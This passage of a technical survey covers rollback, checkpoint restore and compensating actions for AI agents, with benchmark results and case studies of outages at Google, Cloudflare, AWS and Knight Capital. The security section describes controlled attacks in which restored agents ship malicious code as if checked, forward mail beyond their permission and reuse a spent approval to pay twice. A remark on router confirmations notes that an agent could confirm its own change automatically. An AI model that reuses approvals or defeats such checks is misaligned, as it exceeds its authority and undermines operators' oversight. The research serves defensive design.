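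The effect on complete tasks was much smaller. With a recovery step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8% to 41.6%. Two models that were weak at recovery did worse, with EvoCUA-32B falling from 54.9% to 51.6% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 17.3% to 15.7%. The benchmark was run only twice for each setting, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

Individual runs show how a poor recovery can do damage. In one, an agent had to select text and then align it. After an imperfect return to the earlier state, the mouse pointer was on the alignment button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. In another, a terminal window covered the font menu, but the agent continued as though the menu were still open.

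### Counting the runs that recovery spoils

A change in the average success rate can hide such damage. In the STRATUS experiment, for example, undo and retry solved six more problems than retry alone, but that total doesn't show whether undo also spoiled any repairs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, measured both effects directly. They ran an agent on simulated household tasks, stopped it, and continued from exactly the same state with and without the software refreshing the agent's view of its surroundings.

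A rescue is a task that succeeds only with the refresh, and a harm is one that succeeds only without it. The average effect is

average effect = rescue rate − harm rate.

The researchers tried this on 106 tasks, first after giving the agent an outdated description of its surroundings and then with a correct one:

| Agent's information | Rescues | Harms | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
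| Two actions out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |

Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, but the counts show that the same action can help one run and ruin another. It is also unclear why the refresh helped. Better information can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate test, eight of the ten tasks that the refresh rescued still succeeded when the software performed the refresh but hid the new description from the agent.

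Xiao and colleagues then trained a small program to predict when a refresh would help. On new tasks, it raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, rescuing 11 of 300 runs and harming two. It never intervened when the agent's information was correct. The study used only one 14-billion-parameter model, and a refresh is much milder than a rollback, which can discard finished work. Tests of rollback therefore also need to count the runs it harms.

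### From injected faults to live use

Researchers who inject a fault know when it happened and what the service did. They can repeat the run with a different recovery method and attribute any difference in outcome to that method. Such tests are good evidence that a key works only if the service recognises it, and that an early check misses requests that arrive after it. Neither mechanism depends on whether the service is simulated.

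UndoBench's 53.33% is the share of trials with duplicates after the researchers deliberately broke the connection. Neither this figure nor the other percentages from these tests are failure rates for live use. If, hypothetically, one real call in 1,000 lost its acknowledgement, the same behaviour would duplicate about one call in 2,000. Calculating the true rate would require knowing how often each fault occurs and which services a company uses.

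UndoBench also injects only one fault per run. In the same real outage, the payment service may time out, the search for the original charge may return old data, and the refund for a duplicate may fail. Sah and colleagues listed faults during compensation as a separate category but did not test them.

Injected errors can also differ in kind from the errors agents make on their own. In CUA-Recovery, only 19.1% of the agents' own decisive errors were faulty actions such as a wrong click, and most were errors of planning or perception. Hu and colleagues estimate that faulty actions make up 71.2% of the errors in an earlier dataset that relied on injection. An agent that recovers well from a wrong click may still fail to notice that it is working on the wrong year's records.

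Reports from users cover more realistic conditions but have a different bias. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined public evidence about 38 agent products and open-source systems and found 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one, 45 described a failure, and ten were unclear. Rollback led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27. Most of the evidence came from pages where users report software problems, so successful recoveries are probably underreported. None of the 38 systems offered compensating actions for an agent's effects on outside services.

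These reports include problems that the single-fault tests don't cover. One user of the programming agent Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost their own work that they hadn't saved to version control. A user of Kilo Code, another programming agent, found that its revert command removed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

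## Restoring an earlier state after conditions have changed

A restored checkpoint can match the saved state exactly and still be wrong, because people, permissions and other systems change after an agent saves it. Someone may have done more work on the same files, as the Aider user had. A manager may have withdrawn a permission that the restored agent still relies on, or a staff list may be out of date. A payment may have gone out that the restored agent has no record of.

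### Reversing a change that others have built on

Suppose the cloud company's configuration file has three settings for the customer's service: the number of servers, the number of database connections each server may open, and the address of the database. On Monday the agent lowers the number of servers from six to two. On Tuesday morning a colleague moves the service to a new database that accepts at most 400 connections, and switches off the old one. The colleague also raises the connection limit from 50 to 150 per server, so that the two servers can still open 300 connections in total. At noon the company learns that the customer needs six servers.

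| Setting | Before the agent's edit | After both edits | Full rollback | Selective reversal | Roll forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Connections per server | 50 | 150 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Database | Old | New | Old | New | New |

Full rollback restores the whole file, which points all six servers at a database that no longer runs. Selective reversal undoes only the agent's edit, so it keeps the new database address. But the six servers can then open 900 connections, more than twice what the database accepts. Checking that the server count is still two before restoring it to six would not detect this problem. Rolling forward works here only if somebody knows why the colleague raised the connection limit.

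How to restore an earlier state depends on what has happened since the change. Full rollback is safe if nobody has changed anything else. It can also make sense during an outage, if losing the later edits would do less harm than further delay and somebody can reapply them afterwards. Selective reversal works when the later edits don't depend on the mistaken one. If they do, somebody has to work out a new state that fits both the correction and the later edits.

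An experiment in Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, compared full and selective restores on 300 simulated tasks. Each task made one change to an agent's settings, tools or files, followed by a second, legitimate change. The recovery method had to remove the first and keep the second:

| Method | Later change elsewhere | Later change in the same structure |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
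| Restore only the parts that the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run a reversal written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the design, since restoring everything always erases the second change. The drop from 300 to 159 is more informative, because there the second change affected a different item in the same structure, such as another entry in a list, and still often interfered with the reversal. The model-written reversals never succeeded where restoring the affected parts failed. The test also checked only whether the right values survived, so the 900 connections would count as a success.

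A record of dependencies could reveal such a conflict. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a paper on agents that store information between tasks, describes one way to use such a record. Its method starts from a stored fact that turned out to be wrong and traces the conclusions and actions that relied on it. It keeps those that other trusted evidence supports and reruns the rest. The same approach would flag the colleague's connection limit, but only if the colleague had recorded that the limit depended on having two servers.

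### Two security analyses

Zheng and colleagues, who described the duplicated $500 transfer in the ACRFence paper, also collected user reports of similar problems in 12 agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Claude Code and Cursor. The problems included e-mails sent twice, repeated charges and an undo command that reverted the work of unrelated agents. None of the frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Many of the reports concern ordinary retries, so they show that the weakness is widespread but not how often a restore triggers it.

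The paper also tested single-use approvals. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent carries it out. If somebody restores the agent to a point just before the deletion, it holds the approval again and has no record of using it. A simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted a second use in both trials, so the agent could have deleted another customer's data. A service that kept its own list of used approvals refused every reuse, because restoring the agent didn't change the list.

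Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, reviewed 12 systems that save and restore agents and tested five of them. LangGraph and CrewAI save the state of the agent's workflow, Hermes and Cline save mainly its files, and E2B copies the files and memory of a whole virtual machine. The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each system, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and looked for five kinds of failure:

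| Failure | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers approving a file, but the file has returned to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The conversation dates from after a repair, the files from before it | 28.2% |
| Outside conditions have changed | A restored mailing list still includes a former employee | 11.4% |
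| The agent or a tool produces a different result the second time | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection found | 67.7% |
| The agent loses the record of an outside effect | A new access key stays active, but nobody is tracking it | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues defined differences relevant to security broadly, as any that could make the task fail or change its outcome, so their percentages don't show how often a restore causes harm. Lost records of outside effects were rare mainly because few benchmark tasks used outside services, so they could be much more common for an agent that handles payments. An AI pipeline identified the failures, although a manual check found that 98.7% of its positive findings were correct.

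The researchers also demonstrated the consequences in three controlled attacks. Hermes released software containing malicious code as though it had passed a security check, Cline forwarded mail from a real mailbox when it had permission only for a test mailbox, and LangGraph paid an invoice twice under one approval. The attackers influenced the agents' instructions or the services they used, but did not tamper with the checkpoints or the restore functions. An ordinary restore, without that influence, would not necessarily have the same result. The researchers then built attacks from a sample of 30 other failures, and all 30 succeeded.

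Saving more state helps with some of these failures. E2B had none of the first two kinds, because it copies files and memory together. But outside conditions had changed in 55 of its 347 runs, and a copy of a virtual machine doesn't include anything outside that machine. Some checkpoints also contain words whose meaning depends on when the agent reads them. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such references, most often "now". If an agent saves an instruction to apply "the current price" to Monday's order and is restored on Thursday, it will apply Thursday's price. Saving the actual price or date would avoid this.

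### Replaying the result of an earlier action

Because of the output commit problem, saving an agent's progress before an action instead of after it only exchanges the risk of repeating the action for the risk of skipping it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 simulated workflows, each containing a payment, a message or a change to a resource. They caused a failure between the action and the save, then restored the latest checkpoint. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery failed in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action it had not yet performed.

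The ACRFence design instead keeps a separate log of irreversible actions, which survives when somebody restores the agent. Whenever the restored agent tries to act, a second language model compares the request with the log. There are three possible responses:

- If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, the software returns the old result without acting again. A new reference number doesn't matter if the amount and recipient are the same.
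- If the request differs in substance, such as naming another recipient, the software blocks it until the agent or its operator explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- If the request would reuse a spent approval, the software warns the agent before it acts.

This could stop the second $500 transfer even though the agent had generated a new key. But a company may owe the same supplier $500 for each of two invoices, and a model given only the amount and recipient could mistake the second payment for a repeat. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparing model can make mistakes or be deliberately deceived. Their experiments confirm the problem, but they did not implement ACRFence, so how often it would choose correctly is unknown.

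### Checking whether a restore is safe

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding in advance whether a restore can be safe. It also covers forks, which split a task into alternative branches, and merges, which combine them. In one example, an agent is buying a single laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for one purchase and authorizes a payment to supplier R. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare supplier L. The restored copy has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might request a second approval or pay L as well.

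The method relies on a record that the agent can't alter. The record must contain:

- the steps of the task and the results it still has to make possible
- which requests refer to the same action, such as the original approval request and its restored copy
- what the system has already authorized and how far each request has progressed
- which rules apply to a request that is under way during the restore

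The paper proves that all four are necessary. Without any one of them, two situations that require different answers can look identical.

Using this record, the software lists every order of actions that would complete the task within the rules. It removes an order if following it could leave a required result with no permitted way to finish, and repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. For example, a company wants to keep two ways of releasing software available. A normal release needs approval and then deployment, while an emergency release needs deployment and then a report. The rules forbid approval after deployment. The check goes as follows:

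1. The software starts with two permitted orders, approve–deploy and deploy–report.
2. It removes deploy–report. After the deployment, a normal release would still need approval, which the rules no longer allow.
3. It removes approve–deploy, because starting with approval would rule out an emergency release, which now has no permitted order left.

No ordering remains, so the software rejects the combined plan, even though each half is safe by itself. When some orderings remain, they are the only safe ways to continue. In the laptop example, the restored agent can reuse the first approval, but it can't pay L after authorizing the payment to R.

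The proof checker Lean has verified the core of the method. In tests on constructed tasks with up to 128 possible results, accepting a plan took at most 53 milliseconds. But the software examines the possible orders of steps one at a time. Six steps that can happen in any order have 720 orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

The guarantee also requires that every tool call pass through the trusted software and that someone correctly describe the rules and possible steps. This approach suits a purchasing process better than an open-ended repair, where the agent may not know its next step until it sees the result of the previous one. The record tracks authorization separately from completion, so it can prevent a second authorization even when it doesn't show that the first payment arrived.

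### Keeping the work that is still valid

Conditions can also change because a user corrects an instruction while the agent is working. Suppose an agent is measuring how much capacity each of the cloud company's customers uses and calculating possible savings from a price list. Halfway through, the company changes the prices. The savings it has calculated are now wrong, but the measurements are still good, so starting again would waste them.

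*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which information each step reads. When something changes, the software finds the steps that read the old value and every later step that relied on their results. It cancels the affected steps that are running, holds back those that haven't started, and uses the new value to rerun those the task still needs. Other steps continue, and their finished results stay in use. Before accepting any result, the software checks it against all changes since the step began, because a step may read an outdated value after the initial search. It also holds back outside effects until this check succeeds.

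In a test application with ten steps, starting over took ten calls to a language model. Restarting from the first affected step took an average of 7.8, and REVISE took 4.4. None of the 15,939 test runs used outdated results or released an outdated effect. The median response time was only slightly shorter with REVISE, at 669 milliseconds, than with restarting from the first affected step, at 711. Some steps ran in parallel, so making fewer calls did not always shorten the wait.

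The savings depend on complete records. In another test, the software reran 50% of the work when it had full dependency information, 82% when it had half, and all of it when it had none. Rerunning the extra work prevents the software from reusing a result that might be wrong.

Real tasks may also offer fewer opportunities. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users sent while a programming agent was working. Twenty changed the task, and only six of those seemed to leave a separate part of the work unaffected. They chose the messages for variety, so the proportion may differ in ordinary use.

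### Checking again before acting

A compensating action can go out of date before it runs. Suppose that on Tuesday the company's agent prepares a $200 charge to reverse Monday's refund, and a manager approves it on Thursday. By then the customer may have returned the money by bank transfer, or the company may have withdrawn the agent's permission to charge customers.

*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes that agents send such actions to a central service as proposals and never carry them out directly. Each proposal lists the rules, facts and software versions the agent relied on, and the service compares this list with current conditions. If anything relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again with current information. Otherwise, it checks the proposal against the current rules and, if it passes, sends out the action. Compensating actions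 go through the same checks, so the current rules may forbid one even if earlier rules allowed the original action.

This protection disappears if an agent can reach an outside service without going through the central service. In a small test on one computer, the central service issued 18 commands, and the simulated outside service recorded 18 effects. When Salas added actions that bypassed the central service, eight more effects occurred, and none appeared in the central service's records. Comparing those records with the outside service's log revealed all eight within about 0.13 seconds, too late to prevent them. The comparison also depended on the outside log being complete.

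A change in the information behind an action doesn't always make the action wrong. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, give the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective product when the refund limit is £100. The refund then waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can still go ahead. If it falls to £50, or another worker has already refunded the customer, the software must block it. If the product turns out not to be defective, the agent has to reconsider. If the customer's display name changes, only the label needs updating.

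ATR, software by Lyu and colleagues, stores the conditions that justify an action, such as "the refund is no larger than the limit". When something changes, it rechecks only the conditions that the change could affect. In 210,000 runs of 15 test cases, ATR always decided correctly whether to release an action. A system without checks released all 126,000 actions that were no longer justified. A system that rejected an action after any change released none of these, but it also made the agent replan all 84,000 actions that were still justified.

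The perfect score shows that ATR followed its rules, because the same rules defined the correct answers. If a developer forgets a condition, ATR won't check it. Conditions can also change between the check and the refund. The service that issues the refund therefore has to refuse the request if the checked values have changed. It may be able to do this for the order's status but not for a refund limit in another company's database.

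*CoAgent* (2026) leaves more of the decision to the agent. Software notifies the agent when something it read has changed, and the agent judges whether the change matters and rewrites only the affected operations. Developers don't have to list every condition in advance, but the result depends on the agent's judgment. Agents in CUA-Recovery often missed their own errors, though unlike those in *CoAgent*, they received no warning.

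### Two agents and one virtual machine

Other agents can change conditions within seconds. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same virtual machine. Agent A is trying to delete it permanently, while Agent B is trying to replace it by deleting it and creating a new one.

If B deletes the machine first, A's attempt to delete it fails. B then creates the replacement, and A tries again and deletes the replacement. If A deletes the machine first, B's deletion fails, but B sees that the machine is gone and creates a new one anyway. The outcome depends on timing, and nobody has decided whether the company needs the machine. Restoring the machine from a checkpoint would not settle this, because A might delete it again.

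Li and colleagues are developing CloudWeaver, which checks requests from different agents before they reach the cloud provider and uses locks to prevent conflicting operations from running at the same time. An agent that creates a virtual machine gets an exclusive lock on the machine and a weaker lock on the network that will contain it. Other agents can create machines in the same network because the weaker locks are compatible. But deleting the network requires an exclusive lock on it, so an agent that tries to delete it while others hold weaker locks has to wait or change its plan.

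CloudWeaver handles limited capacity with reservations. If a network has ten free addresses and one agent reserves six, a second can reserve four, but CloudWeaver refuses a third agent's request until one of the others releases some. Agents have to take turns only when their combined requests exceed the limit. When CloudWeaver refuses a request, it reports which resource caused the conflict and what the other agent is trying to do. An agent trying to delete a machine could then learn that another agent is replacing it, instead of repeatedly retrying the deletion.

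The only performance test used six operations on Microsoft's Azure cloud:

| Method | Time | Successful operations |
|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| All independent-looking operations together | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

The failed operation tried to add part of a network while Azure was adding another part. CloudWeaver made those two operations take turns and let unrelated work continue. The test did not include the agents trying to delete and replace the same machine. Locks alone don't determine which of those agents should succeed, so a person or a company rule still has to set the priority.

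Coordination becomes harder when one agent needs to undo work that others have used. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes detecting such conflicts but doesn't specify how the agents should resolve them. Planarian avoids some of these conflicts by limiting what an agent can do. Guo and colleagues let an agent try several approaches in separate copies of its machine, but a new copy can't use an outside service that Planarian can repair only through compensating actions, because undoing one copy's changes could disrupt another's work.

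A reservation can also keep compensation possible. In the earlier example of the shared server pool, the company could have reserved the customer's four returned servers until the customer confirmed the smaller service. It would have kept paying for idle servers, but it could have restored the customer's service without taking capacity from anyone else.

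## Rollback of configuration changes in production systems

Companies that run large internet services try to apply a change to a few machines before the rest. They check whether those machines still work and restore the earlier version if they don't. Engineers call this a staged release, and they call the first few machines the canary. *Canary analysis* (2018), an article from Google, defines canarying as a partial, time-limited release followed by an evaluation of whether the change is safe.

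### How a staged release works

Suppose the cloud company wants to change a timeout setting on 1,000 servers:

1. An engineer saves the new setting as version 42 of the configuration and keeps version 41.
2. Release software applies version 42 to ten servers.
3. For an hour, it compares their error rates, response times and crashes with those of the other 990.
4. If the ten servers do no worse, the software applies version 42 to 100 servers and then to the rest, comparing again after each stage.
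5. If they do worse at any stage, the software puts version 41 back on every server it has changed and alerts an engineer.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, releases its software this way. According to its *Code Orange: Fail Small* posts (2025 and 2026), a new version first handles the traffic of the company's own employees, then that of a growing share of customers, starting with those who don't pay. If monitoring detects a problem, software can automatically restore the old version.

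Applying a configuration change to a small group first limits the damage but makes faults harder to detect. If a fault makes one request in 1,000 fail, a group that handles 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of showing no failures. After 3,000 requests, that chance is about 5%. A company with little traffic therefore has to use a larger first group or wait longer.

The health checks must also measure what the change can damage. If the cloud company's agent cut the customer from six servers to two on a quiet night, response times might look normal until the customer began its end-of-quarter accounts. Such delayed harm is common. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reports that He and colleagues analysed 256 incidents in four systems and found that about 38% of the faulty software changes had left the system less able to tolerate a later fault. Monitoring just after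 the release misses this kind of harm, because the later fault hasn't happened yet.

The easy way to roll back a change may not remain available. Adobe's *AEM production code rollback procedures for Cloud Manager deployments*, a guide to its website software, explains that the option to restore the previous code exists only for certain kinds of release, and that older releases need another method.

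### Reverting unless somebody confirms

A wrong setting on a network device can cut the connection an engineer would use to correct it. Many routers therefore offer a confirmed commit. On a Juniper router, the command *commit confirmed 5* activates a new configuration, and the router restores the previous one after five minutes unless the engineer confirms the change. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, includes the same function with a default timeout of ten minutes.

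The router restores the old configuration unless the engineer confirms the change, whereas a change normally stays until somebody removes it. The engineer can therefore get the old configuration back without a working connection or a diagnosis. But a confirmation proves only that the engineer can still reach the router, and customers' traffic may have stopped.

An AI agent could easily make the confirmation meaningless by sending it as the next step in its plan. A separate program that tests customers' connections should send it instead. The method also suits only changes that the device can reverse completely.

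### Gandalf: software that stops a release

With many releases in progress at once, it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem. A change in one service can also cause errors in another that depends on it, so the team that made the change may see nothing wrong. Microsoft built Gandalf to address these problems in its Azure cloud. Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* describes it as a global watchdog that works alongside pre-release tests, rules for staged deployment, and local watchdogs.

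*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes software that collects signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed operations, from across the cloud. It compares the time and place of each problem with every release in progress and ranks the releases by how likely they are to be responsible. A classifier then judges whether the damage is serious enough to stop the release.

Suppose release A has reached machine groups 1 and 2, and release B has reached groups 2 and 3. Machines in groups 1 and 2 begin to crash soon after A arrives, while group 3 stays healthy. The crashes match release A in both location and timing, so Gandalf would rank A above B as the likely cause. If only a few machines were affected and they soon recovered, the classifier could still let A continue.

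Gandalf had been in use for more than 18 months when the paper appeared. The paper gives its accuracy separately for the data plane, which runs customers' machines and carries their traffic, and the control plane, which handles requests to create or change those machines:

| Type of release | Precision: stopped releases that were really bad | Recall: bad releases that Gandalf stopped |
|---|---|---|
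| Data plane | 92.4% | 100% |
| Control plane | 94.9% | 99.8% |

At 94.9% precision, about one stop in 20 is a false alarm. That rate is reasonable if a false alarm only delays a release while a missed fault can cause an outage. The recall figures are impressive, but Li and colleagues could count only the bad releases that somebody eventually recognised. A change that weakened the system without causing an immediate fault might be counted as neither caught nor missed.

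Stopping a release protects the machines that the change hasn't reached, but somebody still has to restore the others. STRATUS, the group of repair agents, also compares a system's health before and after a change, but it doesn't have to work out which of many simultaneous releases caused a problem.

### How often rollback ends an incident

Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, studied 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rollback ended 34 of them (22.4%), according to Andrey Satarin's summary, *How to fight production incidents* (2023). Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, yet engineers ended nearly 80% of all incidents without fixing code or configuration. They usually restored the service first, by rolling back, moving traffic or replacing machines, and fixed the underlying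 fault later.

Ghosh and colleagues counted the measure that worked, not every measure that engineers tried, so their figure is not a success rate for rollback, and the other 77.6% of cases are not all failed rollbacks. Many incidents, such as hardware failures or outages at another company, involve no recent change that anyone could reverse. Staged release also distorts the count, because if software reverses a bad change on ten servers within minutes, the event may never become an incident severe enough to study.

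The figure also comes from a single service and dates from before companies began using AI agents for operations. The newer evidence doesn't provide a direct comparison. The 256 incidents that He and colleagues studied show how faulty changes do harm, but not how often rollback stopped the harm. Operators' reports on individual outages explain more about why a rollback succeeds or fails, but operators write them only about their worst failures.

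### Four outages

Ventrata, a Google customer, reprinted Google's report on its June 2025 outage in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The other accounts are AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), Cloudflare's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) and the 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against the trading firm Knight Capital.

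| Outage | Main recovery step | Time to correct the main fault | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Switch off the faulty function | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region, longer for some products |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Restore an earlier file | About 3 hours | About 5 hours 40 minutes |
| AWS, October 2025 | Repair the address records by hand | About 2 hours 40 minutes | About 14 hours 30 minutes, longer for some databases |
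| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Remove the new code, which made matters worse | About 45 minutes | The firm never recovered the money |

#### Google Cloud

On 29 May 2025 Google added a function to the software that checks whether each request to its cloud services is within the customer's limits. It released the code region by region without problems, but part of the code would run only when it received a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet. On 12 June somebody added such a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region.

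The staged release of the code gave no protection because the policy was not released in stages. Recovery was fast because the programmers had included an off switch for the new function. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched the function off everywhere within 40 minutes. They didn't need to restore an earlier version of the software or risk losing other changes.

The smaller regions recovered first. In a large one, us-central1, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database they shared. Google's software lacked the usual protection, which is to make each copy wait a random time before trying again, and longer after each failure. Engineers had to limit how quickly copies restarted and send some traffic to other databases, which took up to two hours longer than switching off the function.

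#### Cloudflare

At 11:05 on 18 November 2025 Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. This caused a query to return duplicate rows, which went into a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The file normally described about 60 features of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it over the limit of 200. The software that routes customers' traffic crashed when it read the file, and customers began to see errors at 11:28.

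Restoring the earlier file would have fixed the problem, but the engineers didn't know the file was to blame. A program generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database returned duplicates, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. This looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence.

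The team didn't concentrate on restoring the old file until 13:37. At 14:24 it stopped the program that was producing new files and finished testing the old one, and by 14:30 the old file was in place worldwide. If the program had kept running, restoring the old file could have helped for only a few minutes, until the next bad file replaced it. Kubernetes would likewise undo a repair that didn't match its declared state.

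Restoring the file prompted everyone who had been unable to log in to try at once, which overwhelmed the dashboard customers use to manage their websites between 14:40 and 15:30.

On 5 December another configuration change reached Cloudflare's whole network within seconds. For about 25 minutes, it disrupted 28% of the applications that the company serves. Cloudflare already released software in stages, but not configuration. It has since built Snapstone, which adds gradual release, health checks and automatic rollback to configuration changes. Its systems now also keep the last good configuration if they can't read a new one.

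Engineers also need access to the recovery tools during an outage. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so a failure of its network can lock out the people trying to repair it. The company created backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026. The company's own forecast, which is plausible, is that the November mistake would now affect only a small share of traffic before software detected it.

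#### AWS

In the AWS outage, automation itself put an old configuration back. DynamoDB, an AWS database service, uses a program to write plans that list the network addresses where customers can reach it. Three other programs apply those plans independently, so that one can continue if another fails. On 19 October 2025 they interfered with each other:

1. The first program checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
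2. Meanwhile, a second program applied a much newer plan.
3. The first program finally continued and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second program deleted the old plan as part of a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the service in that region.

The first program's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the program acted. The program needed to compare the two plans again at the time of the write.

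The automation couldn't repair the damage, because deleting the active plan had left its records inconsistent. Engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 the next morning. But AWS's virtual machine service, EC2, depended on DynamoDB to track its physical servers, and it had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts expired before they finished, which created more work.

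AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several measures, then limited incoming requests and restarted some of the managing machines. This reconnected the servers by 5:28, but a backlog of network settings delayed new virtual machines for another five hours.

During that delay, automatic health checks made things worse. They treated new machines as faulty because their network settings hadn't yet arrived, and took working capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers turned off part of this automation. An automatic rollback that relied on the same checks could have reversed a good repair.

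AWS switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, and it is building tests for the EC2 recovery process. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* points out that AWS's summary doesn't fully explain why recovery took so long. The summary describes each delay but barely addresses whether better preparation could have shortened it.

#### Knight Capital

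Knight Capital used software on eight servers to split its clients' large share orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares without retesting the function.

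In July 2012 Knight installed new code that sent orders to a new trading programme if they carried the marker that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because orders with the marker didn't arrive until the programme opened on 1 August. As with Google's policy check, the staged release never triggered the fault.

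When trading began, the marked orders triggered Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent orders to the exchanges without stopping. Knight's staff responded by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, and clients were still sending marked orders, so all eight now had the same fault.

The rollback failed because it restored the old code while orders still used the marker with its new meaning. Disconnecting the eighth server, or rolling forward by installing the new code on it, would have stopped the unwanted orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

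Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It could stop the software, but it couldn't simply erase the trades. Getting rid of the unwanted shares cost it over $460 million.

#### What carries over to AI agents

People and conventional software caused all four outages, and no AI agent took part. Cloudflare's file was an input to a machine-learning model, but the file was too large to load, and the model's judgments played no role. These cases therefore give no evidence about how often an agent would make a harmful change or choose the wrong repair.

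These systems would behave the same way if an agent operated them. A policy table that replicates worldwide within seconds would spread an agent's mistake just as quickly. People who have waited three hours to log in will overload a service whether an engineer or an agent restored it. An agent might have searched Cloudflare's logs faster than the engineers did and saved much of the time they spent on diagnosis. But an agent could also have made Knight's mistake, because removing the newest code is often the right response. To avoid it, the agent would have needed to check what the old code would do with that morning's orders.

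### AI agents in commercial operations

Several companies now use AI agents to investigate and repair such failures. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google agent called AI Operator that responds to alerts, looks for the cause and selects a repair. It can carry out repairs for minor incidents by itself, but a person must approve repairs for critical incidents. It then waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert hasn't cleared.

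AI Operator can't change Google's systems directly. It sends each proposed repair to separate software called Actus. Actus does a dry run and checks that the repair relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with other work. If the risk looks unusually high, Actus asks a person to approve a repair that the agent could otherwise have made alone. Engineers can also pause every agent's actions at once with an emergency control, which would be useful if a widespread outage gave many agents the same misleading signals.

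Google also tests what its agents would have done in past incidents. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the full details of the right repair, such as the program and version, so "roll back" alone isn't enough. This standard is sensible because Knight's staff also chose to roll back, but removed the wrong thing.

Google expects rollback to become riskier as AI writes more of its code, because more changes will be made between a faulty change and its reversal. Restoring the old version would also remove those later changes, including any security fixes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. They recommend off switches for individual functions, like the one that ended Google's outage, and AI-written repairs that roll the system forward. Such repairs would also need a staged release.

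Most of the reported benefits are in diagnosis. In a controlled comparison, giving Google's engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause shortened incidents by 10% on average. Dashboards that automatically collect the relevant evidence shortened the incidents they supported by about 44%, though Google doesn't describe a controlled comparison for that figure. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but the paper doesn't give its success rate or say how often its repairs had to be reversed.

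Balasubramanian collected results from four other agents in commercial use:

| Agent | Reported use | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| KRCA | Six months | Diagnosis time down 77.3%; identified the right service in 88% of cases and the right type of failure in 79% |
| XiHe | More than 3,000 incidents in 12 months | Time to find the cause down 25.8%; accuracy of 94.6% |
| OncallX | Requests to on-call engineers | Responded in 21 seconds and sorted requests in 4 |
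| DualLane | More than a year | Accuracy of 96.5% in offline tests; 7.1% agent-induced errors |

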